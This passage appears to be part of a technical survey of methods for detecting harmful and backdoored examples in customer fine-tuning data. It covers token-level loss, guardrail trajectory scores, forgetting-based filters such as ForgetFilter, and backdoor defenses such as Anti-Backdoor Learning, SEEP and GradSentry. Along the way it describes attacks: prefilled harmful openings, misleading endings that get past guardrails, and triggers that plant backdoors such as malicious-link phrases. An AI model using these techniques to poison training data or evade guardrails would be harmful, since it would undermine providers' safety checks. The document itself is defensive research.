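During training, the model predicts each token of an answer from the earlier tokens in the customer's file. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that in ordinary use, the model instead continues from its own output. An aligned model that would never start a harmful answer may still predict the rest of it well when given its opening. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of harmful answers, aligned models went on to produce harmful content over 50% of the time, up from near zero.

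They found the same pattern in the loss. When they started fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, the loss and its gradients were much larger on the first few tokens than on later ones. Averaging the loss over the whole answer can hide this difference. If the model gives each of the first five tokens of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001 and every later token 0.5, the average loss is 2.25 for a 20-token answer, which would probably stand out. For a 300-token answer, the average is 0.80, the same as for a harmless answer whose tokens all have a probability of 0.45.

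Longer answers also have flatter learning curves when the loss is averaged over tokens. If training raises the first five tokens to 0.5 as well, the average loss drops by 1.55 on the short answer but by only 0.10 on the long one. Summing the token losses instead creates the opposite bias. A 200-token answer with a probability of 0.8 on every token has a total loss of 44.6, while a 20-token answer with 0.2 on every token has 32.2, although the model predicts the long answer's tokens far better. Nguyen and colleagues' score uses the probability of the whole answer, so it could have this bias when answers differ greatly in length.

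Keeping the losses on the opening tokens separate would help detect harmful answers that start by complying. It would help less when the harmful part comes later. For example, an answer that begins with a refusal, gives dangerous instructions in the middle and ends with a warning would have an opening that looks safe.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, address this with a safety score that they update as the answer unfolds. They use a guardrail model, which is a separate model trained to judge whether text is safe, and show it the prompt with only the first t tokens of the answer. The Safety Trajectory Assessment of Response (STAR) is the guardrail's probability for "safe":

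STAR at token t = exp(s) / [exp(s) + exp(u)]

Here s and u are the guardrail's raw scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe" at that point. To save computation, the researchers query the guardrail once per chunk of several words. One example answer contains a refusal to provide a script to attack a database, then a harmful suggestion, then another refusal. The score rises, drops sharply and rises again. A provider looking for unsafe passages would therefore want the lowest score in the answer as well as the final one.

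STAR comes from a separate model and stays the same while the customer's model learns, so it doesn't measure training dynamics. But the research behind it shows how much a guardrail can miss when it gives each answer a single verdict. When the researchers added a misleading ending to every answer in a wholly harmful dataset, the share that one guardrail passed as safe rose from 3% to 34%. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the examples that passed. The model responded safely to 14.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, compared with 79.2% when the guardrail had screened the data without the misleading endings.

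Peng and colleagues also used STAR during training. Their method trains the model normally on chunks that score as safe and keeps it close to its original predictions on unsafe ones. On the wholly harmful dataset without the endings, this gave 89.4% safe answers on AdvBench, against 79.2% for discarding whole examples and 3.3% for no defense. The advantage was smaller on a more typical mixture of math problems, harmful examples and trusted safe examples, at 97.5% against 94.2%. The finer score seems most useful when a file contains a lot of harmful material or when the guardrail misses some of it. A provider could combine the two approaches by recording a separate learning curve for each chunk, so that averaging wouldn't hide a short unsafe passage.

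### Few epochs and the cost of measuring

A typical customer job produces one to three losses per example without extra computation, but these losses are hard to compare. With 10,000 examples in batches of 10, the model processes the first batch before it has learned anything from the file, and the last batch of the first epoch after 999 training steps. A low loss on an example in that last batch may mean that the example was easy from the start, or that the model had already trained on similar ones.

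Two or three points are also too few to show much about the shape of a curve. With two, variability is half the difference between them, and a steady decline looks the same as a sudden one. The Panacea and Antibody experiments on math problems ran for 20 epochs, so the separation they showed between early and late training may not appear in a normal job.

The alternative is to pause training at several checkpoints and, at each one, score every example with the same weights. For 10,000 examples and five checkpoints, this takes 50,000 forward passes, meaning runs of the model on one example without any learning. A training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes per example, because the model must also compute gradients. Three epochs therefore take about as much compute as 90,000 forward passes, and scoring adds about 56%. For a one-epoch job, it adds about 167%. With LoRA,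 a training step may take closer to two forward passes per example, since most weights need no gradients of their own, and scoring would then add about 83% to a three-epoch job.

Scoring only twice, before training and after the first epoch, would reduce the extra compute to 22% of a three-epoch job, counting each training pass as three forward passes. The score before training is probably the most useful for the compute it takes, since it records the high starting loss and lets the provider act before the model has learned anything harmful. For files with a lot of harmful data, any further checkpoints should come early, because most of the change in the experiment by Qi and colleagues happened within four steps, and five evenly spaced checkpoints in a long job could miss it.

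Saving the loss on every token requires no extra passes. For answers of 300 tokens, five checkpoints would produce 15 million loss values, or about 60 megabytes at four bytes each. Computing a gradient for every example at all five checkpoints would take much more compute, equivalent to about 150,000 forward passes, which is more than the three epochs of training would take.

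## Forgetting as a test of harmful data

An aligned model can learn a harmful answer within a few training steps, so slow learning may not identify harmful examples. A provider could instead keep training the model on other data and see which examples it forgets. If the new data consists of safe answers, the model should forget a harmful answer faster than the solution to a math problem, because only the harmful answer conflicts with the new data. Researchers first tried the idea on mislabeled images.

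### Second-split forgetting

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, wanted to tell wrong labels apart from examples that are hard for other reasons. Their procedure is:

1. Split the training set at random into two equal halves.
2. Train a model on the first half until it gives every example its assigned label, including the wrong ones.
3. Continue training the same model on the second half only.
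4. After every epoch, check which first-half examples still get their assigned label.

Each first-half example then has a learning time and a forgetting time. The learning time is the first epoch of step 2 from which the model always gives the assigned label. The forgetting time is the first epoch of step 3 from which the model never gives that label again. For example, if step 3 has six epochs and the model gives the assigned label only in epochs 1, 2 and 4, the forgetting time is 5. Many examples are never forgotten.

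Maini and colleagues tested this on image datasets after randomly changing 10% of the labels in both halves. The table gives the AUC for finding the changed labels. The two middle measures average over training on the first half. One counts the epochs in which the model gave the assigned label, and the other is essentially the confidence score from data maps. The last column combines the rankings by learning time and forgetting time.

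| Dataset | Learning time | Epochs correct | Confidence | Forgetting time | Learning and forgetting combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EMNIST | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

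Forgetting time is much better than learning time on the harder datasets. In Maini and colleagues' own figures, one of the two simple averages does better than forgetting time on every dataset except Imagenette, although they write that forgetting time beats the alternatives on all of them. The stronger result is in the last column, where adding forgetting to learning matches or improves on every single measure. Forgetting therefore seems to carry some information that the first round of training doesn't.

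Counting how often the model forgets an example during ordinary training takes less compute, but it was poor at detecting wrong labels. Its AUC was 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. Maini and colleagues suspect that the model learns wrong labels so late that it has little time left to forget them.

They also tested removing CIFAR-10 images based on these scores. Removing the images that models learned last reduced test accuracy by more than removing random images, presumably because many late-learned images are unusual but correctly labeled. Removing the first images that the models forgot improved accuracy when some labels were wrong, and reduced it by less than random removal when all the labels were right. So mistakenly removing good images based on forgetting tends to do little harm, at least to average accuracy.

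The test does make mistakes, though. When a model learned to tell horses from airplanes, the examples it forgot earliest included correctly labeled photos of horses against blue backgrounds and airplanes against green ones. The model had been relying on the background, and these photos didn't fit that pattern.

The evidence on text is thin. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on movie-review sentences and listed ten that the model had forgotten by the third epoch of the second round. All ten had wrong labels, such as "lacks depth" marked as positive. They report no AUC or false-positive rate for text, so it isn't clear how many errors the method missed.

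### Why a model forgets wrong labels first

Maini and colleagues prove a version of the result for a simple linear model with two classes, labeled +1 and −1. The model's score on an example is

score = assigned label × (weights · input)

and the model still gives the assigned label as long as the score is positive. Training on the second half adds a multiple of each second-half example to the weights. The resulting change in the score of a first-half example i is

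change in score = Σ β_j × (y_i × y_j) × (x_i · x_j)

where j runs over the second half, x is an input, y is its label and β_j is a positive number that grows with training. The last factor measures how similar the two inputs are.

The score of a bird mislabeled "dog" keeps falling because the second half contains many correctly labeled birds. These have similar inputs and the opposite label, so each contributes a negative term. A correctly labeled example may instead come from a group so rare that the second half has no other member of it. Its input resembles nothing in the second half, so the terms average out to about zero and leave only noise. If both examples start with a score of 5 and the other birds lower the first by 1 per epoch, then after six epochs the mislabeled bird is at −1 and the rare example is still near 5.

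According to the theorem, under these assumptions there is a point in the second round when the model has very probably forgotten the wrong label but still remembers the rare example. The probability rises with the number of input dimensions. If training continues forever, the model forgets both. It then gives the mislabeled bird its true label, but its answer on the rare example is equally likely to be right or wrong. A provider that trains for too long would therefore also flag rare examples.

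This is close to the similarity factor K in Ren and Sutherland's formula, and it has the same limitation. Forgetting depends on the second half containing something that contradicts the example. In a simulation where the wrong labels belonged to rare groups, the model kept them about as long as it kept correct rare examples.

A more basic problem with randomly splitting the customer's file is that harmful examples will end up in both halves. If the file contains 100, about 50 will land in each half, and training on the second 50 would help the model remember the first 50 because they are consistent with one another. To make the model forget harmful answers, the provider needs a second dataset that contradicts them, and the natural choice is its own safe reference set.

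### Repeatability and cost

Forgetting time is more repeatable than learning time. When Maini and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, forgetting times had a correlation of 0.81 between runs, compared with 0.52 for learning times. Forgetting times had a correlation of only 0.63 between different network designs, but 0.85 for the examples that the networks forgot first, which are the ones a detector would flag. When trained with a different algorithm, Adam, whose variants are standard for language models, CIFAR-10 models learned right and wrong labels at nearly the same time but still forgot the wrong ones sooner.

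In the second round, a large model can fit the new data without forgetting anything from the first half if the learning rate is very low, and can forget nearly everything if the rate is very high. Either way, the provider gets no useful ranking. Maini and colleagues found that rates similar to those in the first round generally worked, although for CIFAR-100 they cut the second rate by a factor of ten. The provider can choose its own rate for the second round, so the customer's choice needn't spoil the test, but the provider would have to find a value that works across very different files.

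The need for a second dataset has also limited the method's use. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024), a benchmark of ways to measure how hard training examples are, left it out for this reason. A provider could avoid collecting extra data by splitting the customer's file, but it would have to repeat the procedure with the halves swapped to score every example. That takes about as much compute as two extra fine-tuning jobs. If the file had 50 examples, each half would have only 25.

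### ForgetFilter

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to customer fine-tuning. Their method, ForgetFilter, replaces the second half of the data with safe examples:

1. Save a copy of the aligned model.
2. Train the model on the customer's whole file.
3. Train the result on the safe reference set for a fixed number of steps.
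4. Measure how much worse the model has become at reproducing each of the customer's examples, and remove those for which the drop exceeds a threshold.
5. Go back to the saved copy and train it on what remains of the file.

Free text has no label to get right or wrong, so the model writes an answer to each of the customer's prompts, and the provider compares it with the answer in the file. The comparison uses ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in individual words and ignores their order:

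forgetting rate = ROUGE-1 before safe training − ROUGE-1 after safe training

If the model's overlap with a harmful answer falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the forgetting rate is 0.5. If its overlap with a recipe falls from 0.9 to 0.85, the rate is 0.05. With the default threshold of 0.1, the provider would remove the harmful answer and keep the recipe.

The main experiments used LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model, trained with LoRA. LLaMA-7B had no safety training, so Zhao and colleagues first trained it on safe examples. They then trained it on a simulated customer file of 5,000 examples. By default, half of these were unsafe, and the rest were a mix of safe examples of the same kind and ordinary questions and instructions. The safe reference set had 7,000 examples, and they trained the model on it for 1,000 steps in batches of 32.

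The experiments used three kinds of unsafe data. The bias data consisted of questions that the given facts can't settle, with a stereotyped answer replacing the correct answer, "unknown". The toxicity data was web text that an automatic classifier rated as highly toxic. The harmfulness data consisted of conversations with ChatGPT answers that human annotators had labeled harmful. These answers vary a lot in severity. One explains how to make a dangerous engineered organism spread, while another suggests ways to get a friend to do your calculus homework and then warns against academic dishonesty.

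Safe training made LLaMA-7B forget some of every kind of data, but it forgot the unsafe examples much faster and more thoroughly. Zhao and colleagues used the bias data to compare LLaMA-7B with three sizes of GPT-2, an older family. The smallest, with 334 million parameters, forgot unsafe and ordinary examples at the same rate. A gap appeared at 774 million parameters and widened with size. The number of trainable weights doesn't seem to explain the gap, because it persisted when they trained only the top layer of each model, which has fewer parameters than the smallest GPT-2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at distinguishing examples by meaning. The trend is encouraging for providers with much larger models, although nobody has tested whether it continues beyond 7 billion parameters.

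### How well ForgetFilter finds unsafe examples

Zhao and colleagues report the F1 score for each kind of unsafe data at three harmful ratios:

| Harmful ratio | Harmful answers | Toxic text | Biased answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 68.7 | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| 50% | 72.2 | 84.7 | 90.6 |
| 75% | 73.4 | 86.3 | 91.1 |

They interpret the rise in F1 from top to bottom as the filter becoming more accurate when a file contains more unsafe data. Most of the rise is probably arithmetic, because F1 depends partly on precision, which goes up when harmful examples are more common even if the detector is no better. A detector that caught 59% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 4% of the others at every ratio would score 69.0, 72.4 and 73.6, almost exactly the figures for harmful answers. For toxicity, catching 77% with the same 4% false alarm rate fits about as well.

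On this reading, ForgetFilter missed about four in ten harmful examples. When 75% of the examples were harmful, it also scored worse than discarding the whole file, which would give an F1 of 85.7. An ordinary content filter may do better. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* reports that one moderation model missed 7.7% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless ones. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different data, but the false-positive rates are similar and the difference in recall is large.

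If conflict drives forgetting, it makes sense that the filter did best on bias and worst on harmful answers. The biased examples are very close to mislabeled ones, because the safe reference set directly contradicts them by answering the same type of question with "unknown". A harmful conversation has no such exact counterpart, and its label may also be debatable, as with the calculus homework.

Changing the settings made fairly little difference. Shorter safe training worked about as well as 1,000 steps, and sometimes slightly better. Cutting the safe set from 7,000 to 3,000 examples lowered performance by only about 1.2% on average, and a low threshold worked for all three kinds of data. But Zhao and colleagues have no automatic way to choose the threshold. They warn that flagging every example more than one standard deviation above the average forgetting rate could remove many good examples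 when only a small part of the file is unsafe. They tested no files with less than 25% unsafe data, and a 4% false-positive rate would lower precision far more in a file that is 1% harmful than in the files they tested.

ForgetFilter also needs a lot of compute. A three-epoch job on 5,000 examples processes 15,000 training examples, counting repeats. With the default settings, the filter adds 32,000 for the safe training and 15,000 for the second run on the customer's file, so the total is about four times that of an ordinary job. The model also has to generate an answer to every prompt twice, one token at a time, which is much slower than computing a loss. Shortening the safe training would reduce the total considerably.

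### Effects on the finished model

Zhao and colleagues compared models trained on filtered data against several alternatives, using files in which half the data was unsafe. A bias score of 0 is neutral, and a positive score means the model favors stereotyped answers when it should say "unknown". The task score is the F1 on questions about short passages.

| Treatment | Bias | Task score | Toxicity | Task score |
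|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the customer's data | 0.00 | 45.7 | 0.03 | 45.7 |
| Customer's data, no defense | 0.57 | 82.4 | 0.45 | 76.6 |
| Safe examples mixed into the file | −0.41 | 79.3 | 0.43 | 76.2 |
| Safe training afterwards | 0.01 | 75.7 | 0.05 | 68.1 |
| Prompting against bias or toxicity | 0.10 | 82.6 | 0.29 | 76.4 |
| ForgetFilter | 0.08 | 83.1 | 0.11 | 77.8 |

ForgetFilter removed most of the damage without hurting performance on the customer's task. Training on safe data after fine-tuning made the model slightly safer still, but it lost much of its ability at that task. One model that had previously explained the difference between a random forest and a decision tree got stuck repeating "and a different pruning". ForgetFilter avoids this because it uses the safe training only to score the examples and then discards the resulting model.

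The toxicity result is less useful than it looks, because an automatic classifier had decided which texts counted as toxic, and filtering with that classifier would have found all of them. ForgetFilter is potentially more valuable for harms that have no ready-made classifier, such as the biased answers. Zhao and colleagues left harmful instructions, which providers probably worry about most, out of this comparison because they had no reliable automatic way to judge the finished model's answers.

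### Forgotten examples can return

A model may still retain harmful material despite a high forgetting rate. Zhao and colleagues alternated between training LLaMA-7B on a file with biased examples and training it on unbiased ones, for 2,000 steps each time. The unbiased data reduced the bias every time, but the bias returned immediately when training on the biased file resumed, and after several rounds the model was more biased than at first. Filtering the file before each round kept the bias much lower throughout.

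*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found that when a model is fine-tuned on a narrower range of data than it had seen before, its outputs change quickly while the internal representations behind them drift slowly. After the outputs change but before the representations have drifted far, the model has stopped showing an ability that it still largely has, and a different prompt may bring it back.

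ForgetFilter compares outputs, so it needs only the fast change. That is enough to rank examples, but a provider shouldn't treat the model from step 3 as cleaned. Word overlap could also be an unstable measure. If a refusal and a harmful opening have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny change in the weights can change the whole answer and produce a large forgetting rate. Recording the loss on the customer's answer before and after safe training would show a smoother change and take much less time. Zhao and colleagues used generated text because earlier studies of memorization had done so, and they don't report a comparison with loss.

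### Dependence on the safe reference set

In the most important experiment for a provider, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on a file containing toxic text, then trained it on a different kind of safe data, using unbiased answers instead of nontoxic text. After 1,000 steps, the average forgetting rate for the toxic examples was about 19%, compared with about 60% when the safe data was nontoxic text. Data unrelated to toxicity had a rate of 20.6%, so toxic text no longer stood out from the customer's ordinary examples. Nontoxic text had the lowest rate, at 7.3%.

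Both 19% and 20.6% are well above the default threshold of 0.1 (10%). A provider using the wrong safe data would therefore probably fail to distinguish harmful data from harmless data, and would delete a large part of the customer's legitimate file.

The forgetting rate therefore mainly measures conflict with the safe reference set. A harmful example gets a high rate if the provider already has safe examples that contradict it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do worse on new kinds of unsafe data and recommend a broad safe set. One of the method's main attractions is that it doesn't require a trained classifier for each type of harm, but the provider still has to anticipate each type and collect suitable examples.

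Legitimate customer data can also conflict with a provider's safe set. This might have been true for the customer Ayala described, who needed violent examples to build a classifier. A security firm might want detailed answers to questions that the safe set trains the model to refuse. Forgetting alone couldn't distinguish these customers from attackers.

One result doesn't fit the conflict explanation neatly. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the test by training the model on toxic text after the customer's file, it still forgot the earlier toxic examples more than the nontoxic examples or the unrelated data. If only conflict in meaning mattered, it should have forgotten the nontoxic examples most. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the pattern, but perhaps new toxic text displaces the exact wording of old toxic text because the two are so similar, and ROUGE-1 counts any change of wording as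 forgetting.

It is also uncertain how much a gap in the safe set would matter with a modern aligned model. The experiment's biased data consisted of questions with short answers and its toxic data of raw web text, so the two had almost nothing in common. Requests for help with burglary and with fraud differ in topic, but an aligned model would begin its answers to both with similar refusals. Training on refusals of one might therefore restore refusals of the other, in which case the safe set wouldn't need to cover every harm separately. Qi and colleagues found that much of safety training acts on the first few tokens, which makes this plausible, but testing it would require a new experiment.

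No one seems to have published a replication of ForgetFilter on newer models, and later work on filtering mostly uses other methods. *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) detects harmful examples from the model's internal activations, and Zhang and colleagues also used internal representations when they tested filters on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The survey with the moderation figures describes several data filters but not ForgetFilter. The evidence for forgetting as a test of harmful language data therefore comes largely from one study of a 2023 model with only narrow safety training.

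### Which safety examples the model forgets

A provider can also turn the measurement around and check which of its own safety examples the model forgets while training on the customer's file. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, did this with pairs of dangerous prompts and safe answers. At several points during fine-tuning, they had the model answer each prompt and used a moderation model to judge the result. For each safety example, they counted

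times forgotten = number of checks at which the answer is harmful, if it was safe before fine-tuning

and treated any example with a count above zero as forgotten.

A 7-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on movie-review sentiment forgot about twice as many safety examples when 10% or 20% of the data was harmful as when none was. The number of forgotten examples could serve as a warning about a file as a whole, but not a very clear one, because benign data also caused forgetting and the number hardly differed between 10% and 20% harmful data.

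The forgotten examples also overlapped heavily across different proportions of harmful data, and across sentiment, news classification and math tasks. They often came from types of prompt that were scarce in the safety data, and the model's loss on them was more sensitive to small changes in its weights. A provider could save compute by testing only these examples at each checkpoint. However, if roughly the same examples fail whatever the customer uploads, knowing which ones failed reveals little about the file's contents.

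Chen and colleagues used the pattern to strengthen the model before customers get access to it. They ran a trial fine-tuning job on general instructions with 10% harmful data and divided the safety examples into those the model forgot and those it kept. They then repeated the safety training, focusing at each stage on whichever group the model was handling worse. They also changed the weights slightly during this training so that the model learned to give safe answers even after small changes. This takes about 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary safety training, but the provider does this training once rather than for every customer.

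After fine-tuning on four tasks with 10% harmful data, the average harmful score was 24.8%, compared with 34.5% for a model with ordinary safety training. The score was also lower when the sentiment task contained no harmful data, at 12.4% instead of 23.1%. Removing the grouping raised the score on the sentiment task with 10% harmful data from 20.0% to 26.4%, so much of the gain came from the grouping. Randomly swapping a tenth of the examples between groups raised it only to 21.1%.

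Chen and colleagues also used the groups they had found with Llama to train another model, Qwen2.5-7B. After five epochs of fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples, it gave harmful answers to 22.1% of the test prompts, compared with 33.1% for a version given ordinary safety training. That rate is still high, so a provider would need other defenses too.

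## Backdoor examples and unusually fast learning

A forgetting test works when the provider has data that contradict the bad example. Other data rarely contradict backdoor examples, because the trigger appears nowhere else. In the customer-service file described earlier, all 20 exchanges that mention a blue teapot train the model toward replying in rhyme, and none of the other 280 contradicts them.

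The rule is also simple, because a trigger is a single feature that recurs in every backdoor example and always predicts the same output. To tell a bird from a dog, by contrast, an image model has to combine many features that vary from photo to photo. In Ren and Sutherland's formula, two examples with the same trigger should have a large K even if they have little else in common, so a training step on one lowers the loss on the other.

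The warning sign of a backdoor example is therefore a loss that falls unusually fast, whereas the loss on a mislabeled example falls slowly. Small-loss selection, which keeps the examples with the lowest loss, would tend to keep the backdoor examples.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction on images in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They ran nine different attacks on CIFAR-10, each altering 10% of the 50,000 training images, and plotted the average loss on backdoor and clean images separately. The backdoor loss fell much faster than the clean loss over the first few epochs in all nine attacks, and it was almost zero after two epochs in six of them.

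The loss generally fell faster for stronger attacks, meaning those with a higher attack success rate (the share of test inputs containing the trigger that get the attacker's chosen output). For one of the attacks, Li and colleagues varied the share of altered images from 1% to 10%, and the loss fell faster as the share rose. They argue that attackers can't easily avoid this fast drop, because a trigger that is hard to learn either fails or needs many more backdoor examples.

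Li and colleagues found that removing the examples with the lowest loss after a few epochs doesn't work well. The curves are averages, so some backdoor examples can still have a high loss, and several powerful attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 examples. Waiting longer doesn't help either, because by about epoch 20 many clean examples also have a low loss.

In a test with BadNets, an attack that adds a small fixed pattern to each poisoned image, only 26% of the 500 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss at epoch 20 (the lowest 1%) were backdoor examples. Picking at random would have given 10%. The figure was 21% on a subset of ImageNet and 89% on a set of traffic signs.

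Their method therefore widens the gap before selecting anything:

1. For the first 20 epochs, train normally on examples with a loss above 0.5. If an example's loss is below 0.5, reverse the training step so that it raises the loss.
2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. Train normally on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to recover accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, raise the loss on the examples set aside in step 2, so that the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the output.

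A loss of 0.5 means the model gives the assigned label a probability of about 0.61. In step 1, the loss on clean examples stays around 0.5, while the loss on backdoor examples falls so quickly that it drops below that level. With this change, every example set aside in the BadNets test was a backdoor example, on all three datasets.

The full procedure cut the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 7.7%. On clean CIFAR-10 data, it reached 88.4% accuracy, slightly below the 89.1% from ordinary training. Accuracy drops because step 2 always sets aside 1% of the data, so with a clean file the model unlearns 500 legitimate images.

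Unlearning was essential to this result. When Li and colleagues instead discarded the 1% and retrained the model, the BadNets attack still succeeded 100% of the time, because about nine in ten backdoor examples were still in the data. Discarding 20% before retraining reduced the success rate to 11.2%, but only 10% of the images had the trigger, so at least half of the discarded images were clean, a false-positive rate of at least 11%. A provider that only filters the file therefore needs much higher recall than one that is willing to change how it trains the model.

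### Later results on images

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, repeated the loss measurements with a different network. They mostly confirmed that networks learn backdoor examples faster than clean ones, and that the gap grows with the strength of the trigger and the share of backdoor examples. BadNets was an exception, because the training loss on its backdoor examples was no lower than on clean ones, although the attack worked well on test images. Wu and colleagues suspect that random changes to the images during training sometimes cut off the small trigger. If so, routine preprocessing can hide the difference in loss without stopping the attack.

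They also found that the model rarely forgot backdoor examples once it had memorized them. A detector that counts forgetting during ordinary training would therefore tend to rate backdoor examples as unusually safe.

Anti-Backdoor Learning was tested against one attack that leaves the images' correct labels in place. When 5% of the training images had the trigger, the 500 images that the method set aside included no backdoor examples, though a random selection would have had about 25. When 10% had the trigger, all 500 were backdoor examples. Class size may partly explain the difference. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the data, so if the attack targets one class and keeps the labels correct, a 10% share means that every image in that class has the trigger. Even a random selection from that class would then contain only backdoor examples.

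Li and colleagues had reported that their method completely stopped an attack of this kind that altered only 1% of the images. The two studies used different networks, and their disagreement suggests that the method depends heavily on the training setup.

In *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023) point out another weakness of ranking by loss: some classes have a lower average loss than others. Their method, PIPD, uses the ranking only to choose two starting groups, taking the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as probable backdoor examples and the 20% with the highest loss as probable clean ones. It then finds the internal features of the network that differ most between the two groups and scores the whole dataset on those features. It adds the examples that look clean to the clean group and repeats the process.

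In a test with seven attacks on CIFAR-10, Anti-Backdoor Learning found an average of 90.6% of the backdoor examples with a false-positive rate of 1.07%. PIPD found 99.95% with a false-positive rate of 0.06%. At those rates, in a customer's file of 10,000 examples, 100 of them with a trigger, Anti-Backdoor Learning would flag about 91 backdoor examples and 106 clean ones, while PIPD would flag all 100 and about six clean ones. Real performance could be worse, since the signal weakens when backdoor examples are scarce.

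### SEEP and text classifiers

*SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested four types of text trigger on BERT: rare words, a fixed inserted sentence, an unusual sentence structure, and word substitutions throughout the text. Fine-tuning lasted only three epochs, which is close to a typical customer job, but 20% of the training examples had a trigger in the main tests.

SEEP begins with the probabilities used in data maps, but transforms them so that differences near 1 count for more:

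inverse confidence = (1/E) × Σ 1/(1 − p_e)

As before, p_e is the probability of the assigned label at epoch e of E. Suppose one example has probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 over three epochs, and another has 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. Their ordinary confidence scores are 0.963 and 0.973, so the second looks slightly easier. Their inverse confidence scores are 370 and 57. The new measure picks out the first example because its probability gets much closer to 1.

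The curves alone were enough to defend against one attack but not another. He and colleagues removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the model and measured the attack success rate. For the inserted sentence, the rate fell from 100% to 4.1% on movie reviews and 5.2% on QNLI, a dataset about whether a passage answers a question. For word substitution, it was still 95.6% on the reviews and 48.8% on QNLI. They think many of these backdoor examples don't stand out as easy because the model needs more training to connect a scattered pattern of words with a label.

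For that reason, SEEP uses the curves only to find the first few backdoor examples:

1. Train the model on the whole file.
2. Take the 1% of examples with the highest inverse confidence as seeds.
3. For each seed, find the five nearest examples in the model's last hidden layer, where inputs that the model treats alike lie close together. Add these to the suspects.
4. Repeat step 3 from the new suspects, and stop when the latest additions lie too far from the region that the seeds occupy.
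5. Remove all the suspects and train a new model.

SEEP removed the same number of examples as filtering by the curves alone, but the word-substitution attack then succeeded only 29.4% of the time on the reviews and 15.6% on QNLI. Many of these remaining successes are ordinary errors, because a model trained on clean data gives the attacker's label to 22.4% of the same test inputs on the reviews and 13.4% on QNLI.

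The next table averages SEEP's detection errors over the four attacks. The last column gives the highest false-positive rate for any one attack.

| Dataset | Backdoor examples missed | Clean examples flagged | Clean examples flagged, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (SST-2) | 2.4% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| Offensive tweets (OLID) | 1.7% | 5.9% | 10.1% |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.3% | 13.4% | 23.0% |
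| Questions and passages (QNLI) | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The news results would worry a customer because, in the worst case, SEEP removed nearly a quarter of the legitimate articles, about 20,000. The model's accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.4%, probably because so many similar articles were left. A customer who started with 500 examples would have far fewer similar ones left, so accuracy could fall further.

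SEEP is also sensitive to errors in its seeds. When He and colleagues chose the seeds by ordinary confidence, a few clean examples got in, and the neighbor search then flagged many more. In the word-substitution attack, the false-positive rate rose from 5.7% to 46.3% on the reviews and from 0.5% to 87.9% on QNLI.

The method still helped when backdoor examples made up a smaller share of the training set. With only 1% of the set altered by word substitution, SEEP cut the attack's success rate from 83.9% to 26.3% on the reviews and from 95.1% to 29.6% on QNLI. It also protected larger models, including Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, though all of them were used as classifiers with a fixed set of labels.

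Anti-Backdoor Learning gave inconsistent results on the same text datasets. It failed against all four attacks on the tweets. On the news articles, it completely stopped the word-substitution and sentence-structure attacks but had almost no effect on the two simpler ones, which succeeded more than 99% of the time. That would be surprising if simple triggers were always the easiest to isolate. The method may have chosen the wrong seeds, which would make the model unlearn clean examples and keep the backdoor. He and colleagues suggest this explanation for one failure on QNLI.

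### GradSentry and generated answers

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoor detection on written answers, using Llama-2-7B and four question-answering datasets of up to 5,000 examples. In the attacks, 10% of the questions had a trigger, and the training answers to those questions included a phrase telling the user to click a malicious link.

GradSentry scores each example before fine-tuning starts, so it doesn't use a learning curve or measure how fast the model learns. It computes the gradient for the model's output layer, which turns internal activations into scores for every possible next token. This gradient is a large matrix, and GradSentry takes a fixed portion of it to save time. It then computes the 16 largest singular values, which measure how strongly the gradient points along each of 16 independent directions. Dividing each one by their sum gives shares p_1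 to p_16, and the score is

spectral entropy = −(1/log 16) × Σ p_j log p_j

The score is near 0 if one direction dominates, 0.25 if two directions have equal strength and the rest have none, and 1 if all 16 are equal. Zhao and colleagues expect backdoor examples to score higher because the model has to learn both the normal task and the link to the trigger from them. GradSentry sets the threshold at the low point between two peaks in the distribution of scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear low point.

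The method found every backdoor example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. F1 was at least 97% on three datasets, but only about 70% to 73% on the fourth, WebQA. Because recall was 100%, an F1 in that range means 42% to 46% of the flagged examples were clean.

Zhao and colleagues also ran GradSentry on files with no backdoor examples, which is probably the most common case for a provider. GradSentry flagged less than 1% of the examples in three datasets but 10.6% in WebQA, or about 360 of 3,401. An honest customer with similar data would lose about a tenth of the file. Two older methods that sort examples into clusters did worse overall, and one flagged almost half of the clean WebQA examples.

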